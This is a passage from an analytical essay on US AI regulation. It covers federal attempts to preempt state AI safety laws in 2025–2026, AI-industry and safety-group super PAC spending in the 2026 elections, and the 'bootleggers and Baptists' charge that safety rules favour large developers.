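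| Form of federal law | Deadline in New York | Deadline in California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-day floor | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Seven-day ceiling | 7 days | 7 days |
| Moratorium with no federal standard | None | None |

The ceiling and the moratorium would both give companies uniform rules, so a company's request for "one national standard" is vague unless the company specifies what the standard should contain.

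*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, describes how groups losing in one institution try to move the decision to another. AI companies have a strong reason to do this because they sell the same model everywhere. If each of the 50 states independently had a 5% chance of passing a law that a company found intolerable, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%. Supporters of regulation also switch institutions, and many turned to the states because Congress was passing nothing.

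In Congress, though, the companies have the disadvantage of needing to pass a bill, whereas SB 1047's opponents only had to stop one. Passing a bill usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption tried to attach it to large bills that Congress was almost certain to pass.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The first attempt was a clause in President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House of Representatives passed 215–214 on 22 May 2025. The clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. LawAI, a legal research group, says the clause would have replaced the AI-specific laws with "essentially nothing".

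Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it.

In the Senate, the budget procedure allowed the bill to pass with a simple majority but restricted it to matters of federal money. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing it.

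House Republican leaders tried again that autumn. News emerged on 17 November that they were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for a think tank opposed to preemption. Trump backed the effort on social media the next day. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill too.

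### What companies asked for and who opposed them

The largest developers made different requests. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House science office that companies should get relief from state rules in return for voluntarily working with the federal government on security. Google asked the same office for federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. Anthropic's comments focused on security testing and export controls.

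The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt. He proposed a federal transparency standard and said it could then supersede state laws. The standard would have required Anthropic's rivals to publish the kind of safety policy that Anthropic already published.

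Trade groups had been asking for federal control since the fight over SB 1047. OpenAI had also been asking for it, until it began backing state safety laws in 2026.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in May 2025 to reject the moratorium. In June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked Senate and House leaders to remove it from a bill they otherwise supported. When preemption returned in November, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists state lawmakers and consumer advocates among those who helped defeat the moratorium.

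Governors and attorneys general had an interest of their own, since the moratorium would have taken away some of their power. They also had staff and access to senators. In Mancur Olson's terms they were, like the companies, a small group with large individual stakes.

### What the 99–1 vote says about industry power

The defeat rules out the strongest claims about the industry's control of Congress. The moratorium failed even though four of the world's richest companies wanted it, the House had passed it, and the president's party controlled both chambers.

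The 99 votes to remove the moratorium show that it lacked a majority at the end, but they exaggerate the opposition to preemption. Once Cruz's deal with Blackburn had collapsed, senators gained nothing by defending the moratorium, so even Cruz voted to remove it. A few days earlier, it had looked capable of passing.

By January 2026, Blackburn had proposed a bill that would preempt certain state AI laws, according to National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists the bill's other subjects as consumer safety, protections for children, platform liability and intellectual property. Her proposal supports the reading that in 2025 she objected to what Congress offered in exchange for preemption.

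Losing also did the companies very little harm. The state laws they disliked stayed in place, and they could ask again, so their opponents had to win every time. The companies' allies tried again within five months.

### Executive Order 14365

Having failed in Congress, the administration turned to federal agencies. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed agencies to attack state laws by other means. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set out several steps:

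- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, the "non-deployment" part that doesn't pay for building networks.
- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state having no such law, or signing an agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.
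- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for grounds on which existing federal law might override state law.

The broadband penalty applied to laws identified on the Commerce Department's list, and the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days started only when that list came out. It was due by 11 March 2026. After the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado in late April, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that Commerce had still not released it.

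The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. Those exceptions applied only to the bill, and nothing in the order stopped the task force from suing over a state child safety law.

The Colorado lawsuit was a poor test of the order's legal theories, although Colorado's 2024 law was the only state law the order mentioned by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order had suggested arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations. The Justice Department (2026) instead argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination while exempting some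 measures meant to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court ruled.

In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

On 1 July 2026, almost four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order's theory was that a state law that makes an AI system alter truthful answers forces the company to deceive people, and so conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The proposed statement applied this theory to laws like Colorado's, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over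 ideology*. EPIC, the privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets its statute, and judges can disagree with that interpretation.

The White House also put political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState. But six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

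### Is there really a patchwork?

Trump argued in his order that "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This overstates the problem for laws on frontier models. By summer 2026, California, New York and Illinois had such laws, and New York had copied most of its text from California's. Their differences matter less than their number suggests, since a company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's usual deadline. The problem is smaller still for startups, because the main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

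The complaint is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which reach ordinary businesses that use automated tools to hire people or approve loans. A small lender operating in ten states might need ten sets of notices and ten legal opinions on what counts as an automated decision. It can't always solve this by following the strictest law, because the definitions may differ without any one being the strictest.

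Another argument for federal rules is democratic. A company won't usually build one model for California and another for Ohio, so Californian legislators can end up setting rules for people in other states who never voted for them. The order called this an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. That claim is doubtful, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the US Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork sold in the state, almost all of which came from elsewhere. Letting one state set rules for others may still be a bad way to run a country even if it is lawful, but the remedy for that is for Congress to legislate.

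National security is a good reason for federal agencies to test models for dangerous capabilities, because they have classified weapons information that states lack. It is a weak reason to stop a state from requiring a published safety policy, since such a policy needs no classified information. It did not support the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state duties without giving federal agencies any new ones.

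Opponents of preemption argue that states can act while Congress is deadlocked and can correct their mistakes faster. Colorado rewrote its AI law within two years. A mistaken federal ceiling would apply in every state, and changing it would take another act of Congress.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that California's SB 53 has been in force since January and many top AI companies are still in the state. She is right that the law hasn't driven the industry out. But SB 53 is a light law that Anthropic endorsed, and it has been in force for less than a year, so its record can't settle what a much stricter law would do.

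### What Congress offered in 2026

The federal proposals of 2026 attached more and more duties to preemption.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Risk plans, whistleblower protection |
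| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New developer duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Published safety frameworks, audits, incident reports |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Evaluators inside the largest labs, reports of near misses |

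Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan later warned that the moratorium would have erased such laws, but her own draft could also have displaced them, though it would have put federal duties in their place.

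Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. LawAI also opposed passing the draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Democrats were split, and a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within a week, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

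On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) said the bill was partly intended to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". States would keep their laws on consumer protection, children and businesses that use AI, but could no longer add duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

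A ceiling of this kind can still raise some standards. The bill would count any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, according to the official summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that SB 53 doesn't give to anyone in California. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, endorsed the new bill after the sponsors made changes, according to Capitol Releases.

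None of this became law. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working that month on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state laws.

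Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterm elections, which changed who would write the next version. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's ceiling on state rules into a floor. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing state AI laws. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets at the start of January will have to be reintroduced.

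A federal floor would give developers much less than they asked for in 2025, because states could still add stricter rules. It also differs sharply from the "minimally burdensome" standard in Trump's order, so Trump might veto it, and an override would need two-thirds of both chambers. Its supporters also have to decide how to determine whether a state law is more protective. A state might require yearly audits but give companies twice as long as federal law to report an incident. If courts compare the laws clause by clause, they would keep the audit requirement and strike down the longer deadline. If they compare the laws as a whole, they would have to judge whether the audits are worth the delay, and companies could argue that they aren't.

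## Election spending by the AI industry and its opponents

AI companies, investors and safety groups spent heavily in 2026 to influence who would write the next preemption bill. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Nonprofits that work alongside them can often keep their donors secret. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, calls these nonprofits "dark money" groups.

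The technology writer Molly White tracks this spending through FEC filings. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

### Choosing officeholders and frightening them

Election money can affect a bill by changing who votes on it. This is expensive because most seats are safe for one party and one seat rarely decides a bill. An exception was the 2025 budget bill containing the moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed by a single vote.

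Election spending can also deter officeholders from taking a position by making them fear becoming a target. This can be much cheaper, since a group can threaten many legislators with the same money. Suppose a super PAC has $20 million and a serious attack costs $10 million, so it can afford two. If only two legislators defy it, both can expect an attack. If four do, each faces a 50% chance, and if 50 do, the chance falls to 4%. The threat is therefore strongest against the few people who write a bill or support it early, and it weakens as the bill gains supporters.

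Super PACs also spend on allies who are going to win anyway. This may buy goodwill, and it improves their record of backing winners.

### The cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign

AI donors copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. According to White, crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on 67 congressional seats in 2024. That included $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, where they opposed the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown. They also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats. Piedmont Exedra reported that a crypto super PAC spent $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary.

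Brown lost, and Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, took credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (quoted in White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. An article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted describes the law as a result of the spending.

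The order of events fits that account but doesn't prove it. Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Donald Trump won comfortably, and the same election gave Republicans, who were friendlier to crypto, control of the White House and Senate. Fairshake's claimed 91% win rate in 2024 is even weaker evidence. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates that year, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

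The 2026 results were a better test of crypto's power. Fairshake's spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Brown won when he ran for the Senate again, although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

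### Who paid for the AI networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, launched in August 2025 with a claimed $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) lists a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman as its founders, with Ron Conway, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity among its other backers. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been a Fairshake spokesperson since 2023. Like Fairshake, the group planned to combine super PACs with nonprofits and to oppose candidates it considered hostile to its industry.

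| Group | Known donors | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light regulation and one national standard |
| Public First | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stronger AI safeguards |
| Meta's California committee | Meta, $20 million | State candidates who favour fewer AI rules |
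| California Leads | Meta and Google, $5 million each; the investment firm SV Angel | Spending on California elections |

The figures for Leading the Future's main donors come from FEC filings, as reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The group's own announcements give larger totals. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, whereas The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it raised more than $50 million between August and December. The $125 million may include pledges or money held by affiliates. By April 2026 the group was claiming more than $140 million for the whole network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

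Leading the Future has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Public First, which launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, also has two arms, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept. Even with that condition, the gift could still have affected elections by freeing other money for campaigns. For example, if a nonprofit has $10 million for research and $10 million for campaigns, a gift of $5 million restricted to research lets it move $5 million of its existing research money to campaigns. Sledge doesn't show that Public First did this.

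Meta put $20 million into its own California committee in July 2025. A month later it gave up to $5,900 each to 20 members of the state legislature, or at most $118,000 in total, which is less than 1% of what it had put into the committee. Meta could spend the $20 million evenly across the 100 legislative seats up for election in 2026, at $200,000 each, or put $4 million into each of five races. California Leads had another $9.5 million at the end of 2025.

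### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, according to Sledge. That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

Most of this spending supported Bores. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together slightly more than Sledge's total. Fortune (2026) put support from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

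Neither side's advertisement mentioned the dispute over AI regulation that had prompted the spending. Leading the Future attacked Bores over the immigration enforcement contracts of Palantir, his former employer, according to the marketing agency Winsome Marketing. Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was backing Leading the Future. Public First replied that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat.

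Bores came second to another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. The attacks may have hurt Bores, but he had roughly twice as much AI money for him as against him, so the balance of AI money alone does not explain his loss. He also faced several other rivals, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. At least $17 million of the outside money came from groups other than the two AI networks. Some voters may have disliked the AI spending, including the spending supporting Bores.

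Leading the Future gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law, and the network did not target him, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". Fortune reported that he pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores.

This makes deterrence the more plausible motive for attacking Bores. Replacing him with Lasher would not obviously gain the industry a vote, but defeating the author of a well-known safety law might frighten other legislators. Leading the Future may also have thought that Bores, as the law's author, would be more effective in Congress than Lasher. If the aim was to keep public attention off AI regulation, Bores thought afterwards that the money had drawn more attention to it instead.

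### How the networks retreated

Both networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had $34 million in cash. Public First had spent $1.1 million.

Campaign finance experts told The Intercept that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become, especially because of data centres. A poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio supports this, with about three-quarters saying they would be less likely to vote for a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had supported. But Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, paid for the poll, and people don't always vote the way they tell pollsters they would. Stronger evidence came on election day, when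 voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The Intercept also traced more than $30 million that Leading the Future had paid to newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group since December, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments were for advertising, production and consulting.

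These payments may hide who worked for the network, though not who donated to it. If a super PAC pays one company, which then pays a pollster, an advertising firm and a consultant, the filings name only the first company. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that the arrangement broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC did not have enough members to act on the complaint, so the legal question remains unresolved.

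### The November results

Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan, and had just over $20 million when it ended. The table shows how both sides of the AI dispute fared in several closely watched races, using figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | AI group and position | Spending | Did its side win? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and Building the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | No |
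| Montana 1st District | American Mission, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | $509,000 | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Yes |
| Florida 25th District | Think Big, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Yes |
| Florida 25th District | Defending Our Values, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | No |
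| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | $960,000 | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Defending Our Values, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Yes |

The candidates' party explains these results at least as well as spending by AI groups does. Every Democrat in these races won, regardless of which AI group supported or opposed them, and the only Republican who won, Ricketts, was running against an independent. Democrats took both chambers that year, so a network that backed Republicans in competitive seats was going to do poorly.

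AI did matter in some campaigns. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her by more than four points. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in several important races. But that anger was mostly about electricity, water and land, so it is weak evidence of what voters think about testing frontier models.

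White's combined figures for crypto and AI can make the AI industry's losses look larger than they were. In the first dozen competitive races to be decided, the two industries' super PACs spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. About $64 million of the money spent on losers was crypto's spending in Ohio. Excluding that race, the super PACs spent more on winners than on losers.

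Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving. *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026) reported Chan's concession on 4 November. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Wiener's win shows that a politician can write two AI safety bills and still win an election in the industry's home city. It is weaker evidence about legislators elsewhere, who may be less well known and have fewer allies.

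*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported in August that money also went into state races, where it could affect AI laws more directly. A few hundred thousand dollars is a small sum in a US Senate race but can pay for much of a state legislative campaign. Meta's $20 million could therefore make more difference in California's legislative races than the same amount would in races for Congress.

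### Spending by supporters of regulation

By early summer, Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only the one involving Bores, according to the article from Lieu's office. As with Leading the Future and Fairshake, its win rate means little without knowing how many of those candidates would have won anyway.

One of those candidates was Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. Jobs and Democracy spent more than $1.6 million in the last week of her primary against Nida Allam, a county commissioner who had promised to take on the AI lobby. The Nation (2026) objected that Foushee had received help from the AI industry while sitting on a Democratic commission responsible for drawing up a framework to regulate it. It called Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC", although the group belongs to a network with other donors.

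The criticism identifies a real conflict of interest. If someone from Leading the Future had spent $1.6 million on a member of that commission, supporters of regulation would have called it an attempt to buy her. But neither case would show capture without a sign that the money changed what she did, such as a new position on a rule that mattered to Anthropic. Most political donors support candidates who already agree with them, and Public First could have done the same.

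The two networks' spending can also partly cancel out. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI companies and wealthy individuals, and describes it as a joint effort to dominate the debate. That total includes both Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future, although they spent millions against each other over Bores. A few rich donors did pay for both campaigns, as the Center says, but a dispute between two groups of donors can give legislators more freedom, because a legislator attacked by one group can hope for help from the other.

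Public First's spending for Bores served partly to reassure legislators who were considering writing AI safety bills. They could see that Leading the Future might spend $8 million against them, but also that its opponents might spend $15 million or more to defend them. Bores's defeat makes that prospect less reassuring.

### Whether legislators changed their votes or bills

Little public evidence shows that AI super PACs changed legislators' votes. After Leading the Future launched, California, New York and Illinois all completed safety laws for frontier developers, and no California senator voted against the final version of SB 813, on AI auditors. Proposals in Congress also added duties for developers. If fear of the super PACs had dominated legislators' decisions, these bills should have struggled to find sponsors and votes.

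That evidence has limits. OpenAI supported the Illinois law, so voting for it did not clearly defy the donors behind Leading the Future. Deterrence could also have weakened the laws without stopping them, since SB 813 and the RAISE Act both lost major provisions.

Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act is the most suggestive case. Leading the Future had already named Bores as a target when she sent back her draft in December 2025, and she faced election herself the next year. But the threat was against Bores, who kept fighting for the bill, and she often rewrites bills this way. No public document shows she was worried about a super PAC.

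Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, told CalMatters that large political funds have "a chilling effect" even on legislators who never become targets. Her claim is plausible, and White makes a similar argument about crypto's influence in Congress. But Bracy did not name a legislator who had backed down, and her group campaigns for AI regulation, so it has reason to emphasise the threat.

Deterrence is hard to measure because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. A super PAC that spends nothing against legislators may have intimidated all of them or none of them. The claim that super PACs intimidate legislators becomes impossible to disprove if its supporters count both heavy and light spending as proof.

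A better test would compare legislators who have reason to fear election spending with similar legislators who don't, such as those who are retiring. Suppose that 60% of each group supported AI safety bills before Leading the Future launched, and that a year later support was 45% among those running again and 58% among those retiring. Support fell by 15 percentage points in the first group and two in the second, so a rough estimate of the deterrent effect would be 13 points. Researchers would have to check that nothing else, such as pressure from party leaders or a competitive primary, affected one group more than the other.

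The same test could show whether Public First scared legislators out of supporting preemption. If it did, support should fall more among legislators running again than among those leaving office, and most where Public First was likely to spend.

Private records could provide more direct evidence. A message in which a legislator's adviser recommended dropping an audit requirement because of Leading the Future would be far stronger evidence than the network's bank balance. So would testimony from several staff members that a legislator had drafted a bill and abandoned it after a threat, which wouldn't appear in voting records if the bill was never introduced.

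The 2026 results probably weakened the threat without ending it. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, and the crypto groups had spent only about $170 million of their $260 million (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Legislators in safe seats might still worry about a primary, where fewer people vote and a few million dollars can matter more. Legislators in competitive seats now have another reason for caution, because after South Carolina an AI super PAC's support may also lose them votes.

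## The charge that AI safety rules serve the largest developers

Two years before Leading the Future launched, the investor Marc Andreessen, who later gave the network $25 million, accused others of trying to capture AI regulation. He argued in a June 2023 essay that some AI chief executives wanted government barriers to protect them from startups and open-source developers, and that people who sincerely feared AI were helping them. If he was right, AI safety laws would be an example of the capture that George Stigler described.

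### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen borrowed his terms from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an article the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. When Yandle started reviewing proposed federal rules in 1976, he expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He also found that companies did not always oppose expensive rules, and that some worried he would succeed in abolishing them.

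Yandle explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove their legal competition for the day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the two groups never have to meet. Yandle's oldest example of an industry gaining from a rule is Magna Carta, in which London's weavers obtained a clause requiring all cloth woven in the kingdom to match London's dimensions.

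In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It doesn't address whether the Baptists are right. A Sunday closing law might prevent enough drunken violence to be justified even though bootleggers profit from it. If a company would gain from an AI safety law, the law deserves close examination, but the public may still need it.

Such coalitions also form to oppose laws. SB 1047's opponents included investors with money in AI companies and academics who valued open research for its own sake. Politicians could more easily repeat the academics' argument for open science than the investors' argument for protecting their returns.

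### How a costly rule can be good for business

A company can gain by supporting a rule that costs it money but hurts its competitors more. This strategy, known as raising rivals' costs, works best with fixed costs, which are the same whatever a company's size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety law requires every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on tests, documents and an outside auditor. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $10 million, and could easily be more than the smaller company's whole profit.

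If the small company closes and its customers all move to the large one, the large company gains $10 million in sales. If it keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it earns $2.5 million and is $500,000 ahead after paying for its own compliance. If five large companies split the customers equally, each would earn only $500,000 from each small company that closed. Each would still pay $2 million to comply, so the law would have to close more than four small companies before any of the five profited.

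Costs that rise with a company's size don't have this effect. A fee of 0.02% of revenue would still cost the large company $2 million, but the small one would pay only $2,000.

Exempting small companies also changes the result. The cutoff in the table is $500 million in annual revenue, the figure California used for the main duties in SB 53.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
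| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 20% | None |
| $100 million | 2% | None |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With the exemption, the law gives the smallest companies a slight advantage over the largest. The company with $600 million in revenue is the most disadvantaged, because it pays almost 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does. But that share is a third of one percent, which is unlikely to put it out of business.

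### Companies that an exemption might not protect

An exemption based on revenue can include companies with large training budgets, because AI startups often spend investors' money on training long before they have much revenue. A startup with $10 million in revenue that spent $120 million on computing for one model would be exempt under a revenue threshold. SB 1047 could have covered it, because that bill's criteria included the cost of training. The hypothetical $2 million cost would be 20% of this startup's revenue but less than 2% of what it spent on computing, so that cost alone would probably not stop it.

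A threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a startup could spend $95 million on computing to train one model, or $105 million to train a slightly better one. Under SB 1047, the better model could have brought audits, a requirement to publish a safety protocol, and lawsuits. Some startups would choose the cheaper model, leaving companies already well above the threshold with fewer competitors at the frontier.

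*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models as the technology advances, eventually including those of smaller firms that might be unable to comply. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813 on AI auditors. He cites SB 1047 as an example of such a threshold, but the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million would have prevented much of this problem. If the price of computing halved, a model that once cost $110 million to train would cost $55 million, and the bill would no longer cover new models of that size.

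Ball notes that developers of open models can't guarantee some safeguards because users can remove them. Money doesn't solve this problem. A law that requires such safeguards favours companies that keep their models on their own servers, whatever their size.

Small companies can lose from an AI safety law even if it exempts them. Suppose a startup with $10 million in revenue runs a free open model on rented computers for $300,000 a year. If the law leads Meta to stop publishing new models, the startup may eventually have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic $1 million a year for access to a comparable one. Its costs would rise by $700,000, or 7% of its revenue, and the $1 million would go to a developer that found the law easier to obey than Meta did.

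Safety rules could help developers of closed models by burdening developers of open ones. No size threshold prevents this, so this argument is better than the one about compliance costs. But it is a narrower charge than saying the rules help large companies, because Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, would be among the losers.

### Sam Altman's call for licences

The best-known evidence for the charge is the testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked him whether tools like his should need a licence, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He supported creating a new agency to issue licences and agreed that it should be able to revoke them. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), proposed "licensing or registration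 requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with internal and external testing before release.

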